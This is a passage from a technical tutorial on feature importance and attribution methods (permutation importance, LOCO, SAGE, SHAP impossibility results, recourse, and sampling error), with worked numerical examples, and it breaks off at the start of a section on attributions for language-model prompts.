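A nonzero score does imply that a feature depends on Y if the feature is independent of the other features given Y. If it were also independent of Y, it would be independent of Y and the other features taken together. Shuffling it would then leave the joint distribution of the data and the model's error unchanged, so the score would be zero. The condition is plausible when the outcome causes the features separately, as when a disease produces several unrelated symptoms. It usually fails when several features produce the outcome together. In the worked example with little noise, x₁ and x₂ must nearly add up to y, so once we know y, a high x₁ implies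 a low x₂.

Conditional permutation does not require this condition. If a feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide, replacing it with a new value drawn conditional on them leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no model's error can change. Any nonzero score, even a negative one, therefore proves that the feature adds information, even if the model is bad.

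This proof assumes that the analyst can draw from the correct conditional distribution. A common method is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce values outside the feature's range. To avoid this, they map each feature to a normal distribution before applying the method, then map the results back. The new data have the correct distribution if the mapped features are jointly normal.

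LOCO does not require estimating the conditional distribution, but it does require training a second model without the feature. Raskutti and colleagues say that it identifies risk-based irrelevance exactly, because a LOCO score of zero means by definition that the best model without the feature is just as accurate. The score depends on the chosen class of models. Among linear models, for example, x₁² can have a positive LOCO score although it provides no information beyond x₁.

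For SAGE with an optimal model under cross-entropy, each gain v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) equals the information about Y that feature j adds to the features in S. These gains are never negative, so the feature's SAGE value, which is their weighted average, is zero only if every gain is zero. But a nonzero value doesn't show which sets the feature adds information to. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which x₂ is x₁ plus noise, x₃ is x₂ plus noise, and Y is x₃ plus noise. If x₁ and each noise term have variance 1, the SAGE values under squared error are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Together, x₁ and x₂ get more than a third of the credit, although neither helps to predict Y once we know x₃.

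A variant called MinShap takes the smallest gain instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1 in the chain. MinShap suits someone who wants to know which features are still needed when all the others are available. However, it gives zero to both coins in the two-coin example, because the gain from either coin alone is zero. Raskutti and colleagues found the same failure in simulations where the signal consisted entirely of interactions.

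Ewald and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data with Y = x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ + noise. The feature x₄ was a noisy copy of x₃, while x₁ and x₂ were near-copies of each other and unrelated to Y. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7% of the variation in unseen data, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. Permutation importance therefore marked x₁ and x₂ as relevant. Conditional permutation and LOCO correctly identified x₅ as relevant.

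They also wrongly state that only x₅ adds information to the other features. x₄ does too, because x₃ doesn't fully determine it. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both x₄ and Y, removing x₄ triples the lowest possible error from 0.01 to 0.03. x₄'s LOCO score of 0.02 is easy to miss on a chart scaled to x₅'s score of about 2, so an analyst should compare small scores with the model's error as well as with the largest score.

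### Why the fit of the model matters

Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, point out that conclusions about the data require both the model and the explanation method to capture the process that produced the data. Suppose that training in the worked example returns g = 1.9x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. This model explains 3.61 of the 3.8 units that the optimal model explains, or 95%. The missing 5% is exactly the amount that x₁ adds to x₂. Permutation importance gives 0 to x₁ and 7.22 to x₂. These values describe g correctly, since g ignores x₁, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₁ doesn't matter in the data, where the two features are interchangeable.

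A bad model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Let f = x₁, where x₁ and Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's expected squared error is 2, whereas always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The SAGE value of x₁ is therefore 1 − 2 = −1. This negative value shows that using x₁ increases the model's error, but it does not show whether x₁ and Y are associated in the data.

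Permutation importance gives x₁ a score of 0 here, because the real x₁ is as useless for predicting the outcome as a shuffled one. A zero score therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, although a nonzero score does prove that the model uses it, since a model that ignored it would return the same outputs after shuffling. An auditor who wants to know how much a model uses a feature should ignore the outcome and measure the mean squared change in the predictions when the feature is shuffled, E[(f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − f(X))²], which is 2 for x₁. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that this quantity equals permutation importance for a perfect model under squared error, so the choice between the two measures matters only for imperfect models.

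Correlated features make the problem worse, because shuffling produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) distinguish using permutation importance to summarize a fixed model from using it to estimate something in the data, and they object mainly to the second use. They trained several kinds of model on data from a known linear formula with ten features. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. It ranked all of them correctly for linear models, which have the same form as the formula, so the inflated scores came from how the flexible models extrapolate.

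The data scientist with the bicycle data faces both problems. Ewald and colleagues conclude from her LOCO scores that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday all add information about rentals. But their result requires the forest and every retrained forest to be optimal, and they don't show this for a model that leaves 10% of the variation unexplained. Nonzero conditional permutation scores would support the conclusion better, because they don't depend on the model's quality.

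### Why a partial dependence plot can be flat

If a partial dependence plot isn't flat, the model uses the feature, because a model that ignored it would have the same average prediction at every value of the feature. But a flat plot doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. Raskutti and colleagues give the example f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and x₂ averages 0, so PD₁(x) = x × E[x₂] = 0 for every x.

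If x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, raising x₁ by one unit raises the prediction by one for half of the cases and lowers it by one for the other half. The partial dependence plot shows only the average, which doesn't change. But if x₁ has variance 1 and Y equals f, x₁ has a permutation importance of 2 and a LOCO score of 1. An analyst can find the missing effect by drawing individual conditional expectation curves, one per case. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves, which would form a cross here.

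Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect on a model's predictions of hourly bicycle rentals. But the model predicted more rentals in the morning on working days than on other days, and fewer at night and around noon.

### Separating main effects from interactions

Hiabu and colleagues write the model as a sum of components: a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair, and so on. For two features this is

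f(x₁, x₂) = m₀ + m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + m₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Without a further rule, there are endless ways to do this, since anyone could add 5 to m₁ and subtract 5 from m₂. Their rule covers every set S of features. Take all components that involve any feature in S and average them over the distribution of S. The averages must sum to zero. They prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies this rule. For two features it is

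- m₀ = E[f(X)]
- m₁(x₁) = PD₁(x₁) − m₀, and likewise for m₂
- m₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂) + m₀.

The decomposition therefore contains the partial dependence plots and adds the components they leave out. It also contains the interventional Shapley attributions, because a feature's attribution is its main effect, plus half of each pair component that includes it, plus a third of each three-feature component that includes it, and so on.

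One example is f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the Shapley attribution of x₁ is 0 because its main effect, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, cancels its half of the interaction, −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. Reporting the two parts separately shows this cancellation, whereas the total alone suggests that x₁ had no effect.

An analyst can also use the components to change a model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries for men who worked 40 hours a week on average and women who worked 30. Everyone earned one unit per hour, and men earned 20 more regardless of hours. Retraining without sex left the median gap between the predictions for men and women at 29.79, because hours predict sex in these data. Removing every component that involved sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that come from the difference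 in hours. To justify this, an analyst has to assume that sex affects salary both directly and through hours, and regard only the direct effect as unfair.

The decomposition is unique only under this rule. Another rule gives different components, which correspond to conditional Shapley attributions instead. Computing all the components exactly is practical only if the model has few features or combines few at a time, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. Boosted trees of limited depth combine few features at a time. If a model adds a tree that uses two features to a tree that uses three others, for example, the calculation needs 10 averages instead of 31.

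Unrealistic inputs are a more serious problem. If x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, the models x₁x₂ and x₁² agree on every real case. Yet the decomposition of x₁x₂ contains an interaction and no varying main effect, while that of x₁² contains only a main effect. We can't determine from the data which description is right. Hooker and Mentch describe an older alternative that fits the components only where the data lie. It requires an estimate of the features' joint distribution, which is unlikely to be accurate when there are many features. Hiabu and colleagues add that a model that predicts well may still estimate individual components badly.

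### Choosing by question

For the fourth question in the table, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing the association directly, since it involves only one feature and the outcome.

| Question | Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this model's accuracy rely on the feature? | Permutation importance | The model behaves sensibly on shuffled inputs | Correlated features score high, but their scores collapse under conditional permutation |
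| Does the feature add information about the outcome to the others? | Conditional permutation importance | The replacement values follow the correct conditional distribution | The altered rows are easy to tell from real ones |
| Could we stop collecting it? | LOCO, also for groups of correlated features | Both models are close to the best in their class | Scores are negative, or features with low scores cause a large loss when dropped together |
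| Is it related to the outcome by itself? | A direct test of independence, or a model that uses only this feature | The test or model can detect the kind of relationship present | A scatter plot shows a pattern that the test misses |
| What is its share of the model's predictive performance? | SAGE with the conditional value function | The model is close to optimal, and the Shapley axioms suit the purpose | Scores are clearly negative |
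| How does the average prediction change with it? | Partial dependence plot | The feature has a similar effect in most cases, and the combined inputs are realistic | The curves for individual cases cross |
| Which effects depend on several features together? | Functional decomposition | The model combines few features at a time, and the combined inputs are realistic | Equally accurate models have very different components |

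## What feature attributions do not reveal about changes to an input

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant and tells her that her income had an attribution of −0.75. She may well conclude that a higher income would have raised her score. If the model is linear and her income is below average, she is right. For other models she may be wrong, because the attribution compares her income with the incomes in the reference, while her question is about incomes close to her own.

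A feature can have a negative attribution even when increasing it raises the model's output. A proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the model f(x) = x² − x. Let x = 1, and let the reference be √0.75 or −√0.75 with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0. The references average 0 and their squares are both 0.75, so the model's average output over them is 0.75. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the output minus this average, so the only feature, x, gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11.

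The −0.75 is the average of two comparisons. The model returns 1.616 at −0.866, so x = 1 lowers the output by 1.616 compared with that reference. It returns −0.116 at 0.866, so x = 1 raises the output by 0.116 compared with this nearer reference. The nearer reference gives the sign that the applicant wants, but the difference from the farther one is larger, so the average is negative.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a feature's attribution changes sign when the data changes, although the model and the person stay the same. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person has x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, x₂² averages 13 and the attribution of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, x₂² averages 28 and the attribution is 28 − 16 = +12. Raising x₂ lowers the output in both cases, because the slope at x₂ = 4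 is −8.

### Three models with one attribution

Even with the prediction and the average prediction, an attribution does not reveal how changing the input would change the prediction. All three models below return 0 at x = 1 and average 0.75 over the two references. The third returns 0.75 up to x = 0.866, falls linearly to 0 at x = 0.9, and stays at 0 beyond that.

| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Change in output when x rises to 1.1 |
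|---|---|---|
| x² − x | −0.75 | +0.11 |
| 0.75 − 0.75x | −0.75 | −0.075 |
| 0.75, then a drop, then 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

In the third model, x is locally irrelevant in the sense of Raskutti and colleagues, since small changes to it don't affect the output. So the applicant can't tell from the attribution of −0.75 whether to raise or lower x, or whether a small change would have any effect.

### The theorem as a hypothesis test

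Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any attribution method that is complete and, in their sense, linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, but their linearity is a condition on additive models only. If

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

then feature j's attribution in f must equal its attribution in the one-feature model fⱼ, with the same reference values for that feature. Together the two conditions determine the attributions of every additive model: feature j gets fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)], with Xⱼ drawn from the reference.

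The user's question can be treated as a hypothesis test between two claims about how the model f behaves near the input x, such as "raising feature j raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The user applies a rule, possibly randomized, to the attributions to decide between them. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its specificity is the lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis among all models for which the second is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and accepts the first hypothesis with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. Under the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher sum.

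The result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to allow changes to a model's behaviour away from x without changing it near x, as piecewise linear functions and neural networks are. Second, the reference must have some probability of falling outside the region the question is about. In the example, both references lie outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

The proof then generalizes the table:

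1. Take two additive models that differ only in fⱼ. Near xⱼ, one version of fⱼ rises and the other falls.
2. Feature j's attribution is fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. The average depends partly on references outside the region, where nothing constrains fⱼ.
3. Raise or lower one version of fⱼ out there until both models give feature j the same attribution. The other features' attributions already agree.
4. Any rule that uses only the attributions now accepts "rises" with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability p on one and 1 − p on the other.

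This result concerns the worst case. If the output fell in nine in ten of the models that a user might meet with an attribution of −0.75, predicting a fall would be right 90% of the time. But she would need to learn that proportion from another source, since she can't determine from the attribution which kind of model she has.

Some later papers misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it proves that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". They can coexist. The theorem describes what happens to methods that have both properties, so it would apply to no method if they couldn't.

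### Which versions of SHAP it covers

Bilodeau and colleagues show that interventional SHAP is complete and linear. So are the single-reference version and Integrated Gradients. They leave conditional SHAP open.

Conditional SHAP is complete but doesn't meet the linearity condition when features are dependent. In the earlier example of f = 2x₁ + x₂ with an unused copy of x₁, conditional SHAP gave x₁ only 0.5, but in the one-feature model 2x₁ the attribution of x₁ is 1.

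Using conditional SHAP does not help here. Each model in the table has a single feature, which has no other features to depend on, so conditional SHAP also returns −0.75 for all three.

### Evidence from trained models

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and evaluated attributions on two tasks. The first was recourse, which means determining whether changing a feature would improve the output. The second was recognizing spurious features, defined here as features whose value makes no difference near the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did no better than random guessing. The experiments first appeared in 2022, and the revised paper came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, so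 they cover networks of that period. The theorem still applies to larger networks, which meet the richness assumption even more easily.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) points out that attribution methods also don't account for what a person can change, which matters for recourse. They may therefore highlight a feature such as age to a rejected loan applicant, even when changing another feature would get the loan.

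*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) compares the SHAP and LIME lists for one insurance policyholder with four recommended changes to the building. The model predicted a loss ratio (claims relative to premiums) of 0.40, against an average of 0.32, and the recommendations would lower it to between 0.17 and 0.34. Six of the ten features in each list were ones the policyholder couldn't change or, for the cause of damage, couldn't know in advance. The attributions of the four changeable features in the SHAP list summed to about −0.002, which didn't show that changing those features could cut the prediction by more than half.

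The lists were of some use, since basement type had the largest SHAP attribution in absolute value and the largest LIME weight, and three of the four recommendations changed it. But its SHAP attribution was −0.041, meaning that the existing basement already lowered the predicted losses compared with the average. A policyholder who looked only for features that raised the prediction would have left the basement unchanged. This is a single case, described in the paper as illustrative.

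### Can more attributions answer the question?

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the theorem sets too high a standard for a single attribution. SHAP at one input describes only that input, while the user's question is about a neighbourhood, so she should look at how the attribution changes as the feature changes. For an additive model, this change equals the change in the output. In the first example, the attribution at any x is x² − x − 0.75, so it rises from −0.75 at x = 1 to −0.64 at x = 1.1, and the output also rises by 0.11.

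According to *InstaSHAP*, the real limitation of SHAP is its handling of interactions. When features interact, a feature's attribution can fall even as increasing that feature raises the output. One example is f = x₁x₂ − 0.75x₁, where the two features are independent and average 0. SHAP gives x₁ its main effect plus half of the interaction, which is −0.75x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂. When x₂ = 1, this attribution is −0.25x₁, which falls as x₁ rises, while the output is 0.25x₁, which rises.

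Adding the attributions of both features would give the right change. But by completeness, that sum is the prediction minus a constant, and the user could have got the prediction from one query.

Even for additive models, the objection relies on having the whole curve. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP, like an anchor with imperfect precision, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the model is a sum of one-feature trees. This is because SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and on f at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a random sample of other inputs almost surely contains none of these. A deep enough tree can therefore take any values on the sample and still produce the required attributions.

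The result extends to any finite number of explanations. Attributions at x = 1 and x = 1.1 give the difference between those two points, but a deep tree's output can vary arbitrarily between them. The same is true of plain queries, so this is a limit on what anyone can learn about an arbitrary model from a finite number of points. It matters more for attributions because users tend to read them as descriptions of how the model behaves near the input.

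### Useful advice can't always vary smoothly

An attribution designed specifically for recourse avoids the problem of distant references, but it runs into a different impossibility. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two properties:

- Recourse sensitivity: the attributions, read as a direction in which to change the features, lead to a good enough outcome for everyone who can reach one. Attributions of −2 and 1, for instance, mean lowering the first feature by two units for each unit added to the second. Each person can move at most a distance δ. Only the direction counts, and for people who can't reach a good outcome any attribution will do.
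- Robustness: the attributions vary continuously with the input, so that people with nearly the same features get nearly the same advice.

For any δ > 0, there is provably a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. This holds for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, such as getting approved or raising a score by 10 points. Some change of output must achieve the goal, and doing nothing must not always achieve it.

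The running example is a program that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. The program computes the average brightness of the person and of the background, and accepts the picture if the squared difference is at least 5,961, so the two averages must differ by at least about 77 brightness levels.

Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the user can change x by up to 100 by lightening or darkening the background.

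- At x = −50, lowering x by 27 gets the picture accepted. Raising it can't, because the user would get no further than 50. The attribution must be negative.
- At x = 50 the situation is reversed, and the attribution must be positive.
- At x = 0, the person is midway between the two decision boundaries, −77 and 77. Either direction works.

A continuous attribution that is negative at −50 and positive at 50 must be zero somewhere in between. An attribution of zero recommends no change, but the program rejects every picture in that range and the user could fix every one of them, so zero isn't allowed anywhere in the range.

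Fokkema and colleagues made 53 pictures of this kind and ran several popular methods on them. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME pointed to a useful change. For another, every method gave all the pixels nearly the same value. Changing the pixels according to these values would make the whole picture lighter or darker, or leave it as it is, without affecting the contrast.

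The theorem guarantees only that a continuous method fails for some input, and such inputs may be very few. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which gives a workable direction of change for every picture except the one at exactly x = 0. However, the slope is also tiny for pictures near 0, so a user who reads it as importance would think that brightness hardly matters.

The nearest counterfactual always gives useful advice when any exists, but it is not robust, because its advice can change abruptly between similar inputs. It recommends lightening the background at x = −1 and darkening it at x = 1. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse if they had to choose. That seems right, since two people with almost identical photos can get opposite instructions and both succeed by following them.

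### When the conflict disappears

The two properties are compatible for some models. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, each rejected input has exactly one nearest accepted input, and that nearest input changes continuously as the rejected input changes. This is true of linear classifiers, and would be true of a photo program that accepted only backgrounds at least 77 levels darker than the person.

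Fokkema and colleagues show that, even without convexity, nearest counterfactuals vary continuously wherever the nearest good outcome is unique, provided that the set of good outcomes doesn't shift suddenly from one person to the next. For an ordinary accept-or-reject decision without constraints, ties for the nearest good outcome have probability zero if the inputs have a density. But everyone close to a tie still has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

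When people can change only one feature, the paper gives the exact condition for avoiding the conflict. Everyone who needs a better outcome and can get one must be assigned a direction that works for them, and the people told to raise a feature must not come arbitrarily close to those told to lower it. People told to change different features must also be kept apart, as must anyone told to do nothing. The photo program meets this condition if the user can change x by only 70. No allowed change then helps pictures between −7 and 7, so the attribution can pass through zero there without failing anyone who could get a better outcome. Giving users more freedom to change their pictures creates the conflict.

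When the conflict is real, the simplest response is to return several options. The user at x = 0 can be told that lightening or darkening the background by 77 levels would work, and the users at −1 and 1 can also be given both options. An option still disappears abruptly when it goes out of reach (darkening the background stops working at x = −23), but the other option remains, so nobody's advice reverses.

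Another response is to explain the decision using a better feature. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, whichever side of zero it is on. This approach requires finding a feature in which the model is simple, which was easy for this program but may be hard for a neural network.

### Restricting the model

The conclusion of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also need not hold if the user knows that the model is simple. If she knows that f is linear, an interventional attribution is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average. In the example, an attribution of −0.75 at a distance of 1 means a weight of −0.75. Only the second of the three models in the table fits, so she can predict the effect of any change.

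Günther and colleagues prove that several kinds of explanation become informative under weaker restrictions. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A gradient is informative if both the slope and its rate of change are limited. Limiting the slope alone isn't enough, because the slope could reverse immediately next to the input.

A limit on how fast the slope changes gives a usable guarantee. If the slope at x is 1 and it changes by at most 2 per unit, then raising x by t raises the output by at least t − t². Any increase in x smaller than 1 therefore raises the output. An analyst with only black-box access can estimate the slope from two nearby queries, but needs knowledge of the model to limit how fast the slope changes.

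A restriction that helps one method may not help another. The first two models in the table both satisfy this limit, since their slopes change by 2 and by 0 per unit. Yet both have an attribution of −0.75 and they respond to an increase in opposite ways, so smoothness alone isn't enough to infer the direction of the response from a SHAP value. Günther and colleagues accordingly call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also stress that recipients of the explanation must be told the limit. A lender can choose a shallow tree and publish its depth, but an outside auditor usually has to trust that the published depth is correct.

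### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then querying the model about it. The simplest case takes two queries, one at the original input and one at the changed input. This is also the only case in which a complete attribution is certain to answer the question. Sarpong and Commey note that if the input and a single reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, completeness forces a nonzero attribution for that feature. If the method also assigns zero to features that are equal in both, that feature's attribution equals the difference between the two outputs, which the two queries already provide.

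Most people want to know about a range of changes. For f = x² − x at x = 1, a user might ask whether any value up to 1.5 would raise the output by at least 0.5. A short procedure is enough:

1. Write down which feature may change, over what range, and how large an improvement counts. Decide which other features stay fixed.
2. Query the model at the original input.
3. Query it at evenly spaced values across the range.
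4. If one of them reaches the target, report that value. If none does, report the largest improvement and the spacing.

The number of queries needed depends on how fast the output can change. Let δ now be the length of the range, and suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of input. If the best value beats the target by ε, every value in the range within ε/L of it also reaches the target. If queries are spaced 2ε/L apart, starting ε/L from the end of the range, at least one will land on such a value. Lδ/(2ε) queries, rounded up, are therefore enough.

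In the example, L = 2 and δ = 0.5. The best value, 1.5, gives an improvement of 0.75, which exceeds the target by ε = 0.25. The formula requires two queries, at 1.125 and 1.375, and the second gives an improvement of 0.516. In practice the user doesn't know ε in advance, so she chooses the smallest margin she would not want to miss.

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a version that draws the values at random, and they give 2ε/(Lδ) as a lower bound on the chance that a single query succeeds. This bound holds if the best value has enough room on both sides. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, as here, the guaranteed chance is only half as large. The formula gives 50% in the example, but only values above 1.366 reach the target, so the true chance is 27%. Someone who relied on the formula would make five queries and expect about a 3% chance of missing the improvement, but the true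 chance is 21%. With the halved bound of 25%, eleven queries are enough to keep this risk below 5%.

If a search finds a value that works, the result holds whatever L is. An unsuccessful search proves that no value beats the target by more than ε, but only if L is correct. A decision tree's output can jump at any point, so no L can limit how fast it changes, and an unsuccessful search of a numeric feature rules out only the values tried. If a feature has only a few possible values, the user can try them all.

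Querying the model directly takes fewer queries than attribution. An exact interventional Shapley calculation with ten features and 100 references takes about 100,000 queries, although sampling reduces this. The advantage shrinks when several features may change together, since two test values for each of ten features already make 1,024 combinations. Testing one feature at a time takes far fewer queries, but if a lender requires both a job and savings, it finds no change that would get an applicant with neither approved.

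*Feature Responsiveness Scores* uses the one-at-a-time search as the basis for an alternative to attributions. A feature's score is the share of the person's possible changes to it that lead to the desired prediction. In the example above, x would score 0.27 if every value between 1 and 1.5 were equally likely. A score of zero means that no permitted change to that feature alone would help. Many applicants hope to learn from an attribution whether changing a feature would help.

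The score depends on a list, which someone has to write, of what each person can change. In the paper's lending example, age can't change and recent payments can only increase. Some features also change together. A customer who waits five years for a longer account history will be five years older, so the query has to change both features.

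## Measuring sampling error and instability under retraining

Most of the examples so far were small enough to compute exactly. A model with 30 features has about a billion coalitions, so programs estimate its attributions from random samples. An explanation can therefore change even when nobody has changed the question, and it can do so for three reasons:

- Sampling inside the method: another run draws different feature orders, coalitions or altered inputs.
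- The finite dataset: other references or test cases would give different averages.
- The training run: retraining with a new random seed or new data produces a different model to explain.

Caraker and colleagues compared some of these sources for a neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They explained one fixed network 20 times, each time with 50 new reference cases. For 11% of the pairs, more than a tenth of the runs disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. With 200 reference cases, the share of such pairs fell to 4%. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, the share rose to 87%. An error bar based only on the first experiment would have left out most of the variation.

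### Sampling feature orders

The simplest estimator of interventional Shapley values follows their definition. It draws a random order of the features and a random reference, switches the features on one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. The average of each feature's changes over many draws is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated runs.

The typical error of such an average is its standard error, the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the square root of the number of draws. If a feature's recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, 1,600 draws give a standard error of 0.4/40 = 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

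Take the earlier model f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, with an input of (1, 1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0, 0). In each order, the last feature gets the joint effect of 6. Suppose that in 100 random orders x₁ comes last 36 times, x₂ 30 times and x₃ 34 times. The estimates are then 4.16, 1.80 and 2.04, while the exact values are 4, 2 and 2. The estimates still satisfy efficiency because they sum to 8, the change in the model's output, but they violate symmetry because x₂ and x₃ play the same role in the model and get different values.

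The estimates still sum to exactly 8, because the changes within each order sum to 8. An unused feature would still get exactly 0, because it doesn't change the output in any draw. Linearity also holds if the analyst uses the same draws for every model. Symmetry fails, because x₂ and x₃ are interchangeable but have different estimates.

Completeness depends on using whole orders. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a version that draws separate coalitions for each feature. This makes the features' errors independent, which simplifies statistical tests, but the errors no longer cancel in the sum. With 100 draws per feature in the example, the total would typically differ from 8 by about 0.5.

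### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates all the attributions at once. It samples coalitions, computes v(S) for each, and finds the attributions that minimize

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − Σ φᵢ]²,

where the inner sum covers the features in S. The attributions must also sum to v(N), and v of the empty coalition is 0. The weight is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

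where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley value.

With three features, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have the same weight. In the example, the squared errors of the attributions (4, 2, 2) sum to 60, as in the earlier comparison with the Banzhaf values. No other division of the 8 units gives a smaller sum.

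When the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, it still enforces completeness, but the dummy axiom can fail. Suppose f = 8x₁x₂, with an unused feature x₃, and the sample contains only {x₁, x₃}, {x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, all worth 0. The best fit is (8, 4, −4), whereas the Shapley values are (4, 4, 0). A sample this small is extreme, and the error disappears once all six coalitions are included. But an auditor who needs unused features to get exactly zero is better off sampling whole feature orders.

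Sarpong and Commey write that KernelSHAP's estimates match exact Shapley values in expectation. This is only approximately true in small samples, but Goldwasser and Hooker cite a proof that the bias becomes negligible and the errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. They also describe KernelSHAP as more efficient than sampling each feature separately.

### Checking convergence and rankings

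To check whether an estimate has converged, an analyst can compute the standard errors, repeat the run with a new seed, and see whether the results differ by about as much as the standard errors predict. How small the errors need to be depends on the question. A standard error of 0.01 is small for an attribution of 0.30, but too large to tell whether a feature with 0.27 matters more than one with 0.26, because the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 0.014. Reducing that to half the 0.01 gap would take 12,800 draws per feature instead of 1,600.

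Many users look only at the ranking, so Goldwasser and Hooker test it directly. The analyst picks the top feature for having the highest estimate, so its position is partly due to luck. Their test accounts for this by calculating how unlikely so large a lead would be if the feature had ranked first without truly being the most important.

Suppose three features have independent estimates of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.01. The test of first place gives a p-value of 0.034, so first place is settled at the 5% level. The test of second place gives a p-value of 0.48, so the order of the other two features remains unsettled. The procedure works down the ranking and stops at the first failure. With a probability of at least 95%, all the places it accepts are correct. For a K chosen in advance, a second procedure tests whether the top K features belong in the top K, regardless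 of their order.

An analyst can't simply keep drawing samples until the test succeeds, because each repeat of the test adds another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker instead either use a test designed to be repeated or calculate how many more samples the unclear pairs need. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed estimates with known variances. KernelSHAP's estimates are slightly correlated, but in the experiments the tests remained valid and somewhat cautious.

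### What an error bar covers

More random draws don't make up for a small dataset. Suppose an analyst shuffles a feature many times and records the average increase in loss for each test case. If these averages have a standard deviation of 5 across 400 cases, the standard error of the importance score is 0.25, and further shuffling won't reduce it.

The table draws on the review of intervals and tests by Ewald and colleagues.

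| Source of the error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws for one prediction | Sampling inside the method | Other reference data, retraining |
| Differences between test cases, with a fixed model | Sampling and the choice of test cases | Retraining |
| Models retrained with new seeds on the same data | Randomness in training | Other datasets |
| Models retrained on resampled data | Sampling, data and training | Other kinds of model |
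| A set of different models that are about equally accurate | The choice among those models | Other datasets, unless the analyst resamples them too |

The fourth row needs a correction because resampled training sets share many data points, so the resulting models vary less than models trained on fresh data would. Ewald and colleagues describe wider intervals that allow for this. They also recommend adjusting for the number of features tested. If 20 irrelevant features each have an independent 5% chance of looking important, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

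The breast cancer data show the difference between the third and fourth rows. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models, each with its own seed and train-test split, and found 162 unstable pairs of features. They found 102 when they changed only the seed, so about a third of the instability came from changing the data.

### When the model's own output is random

A language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study how this affects the Shapley axioms. They remove parts of a prompt and turn each answer into a number, such as its sentiment or its similarity to the answer to the full prompt. This number is the value v(S), where S is the set of parts kept, so v(S) is random.

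For a prompt with two parts, A and B, the attributions are

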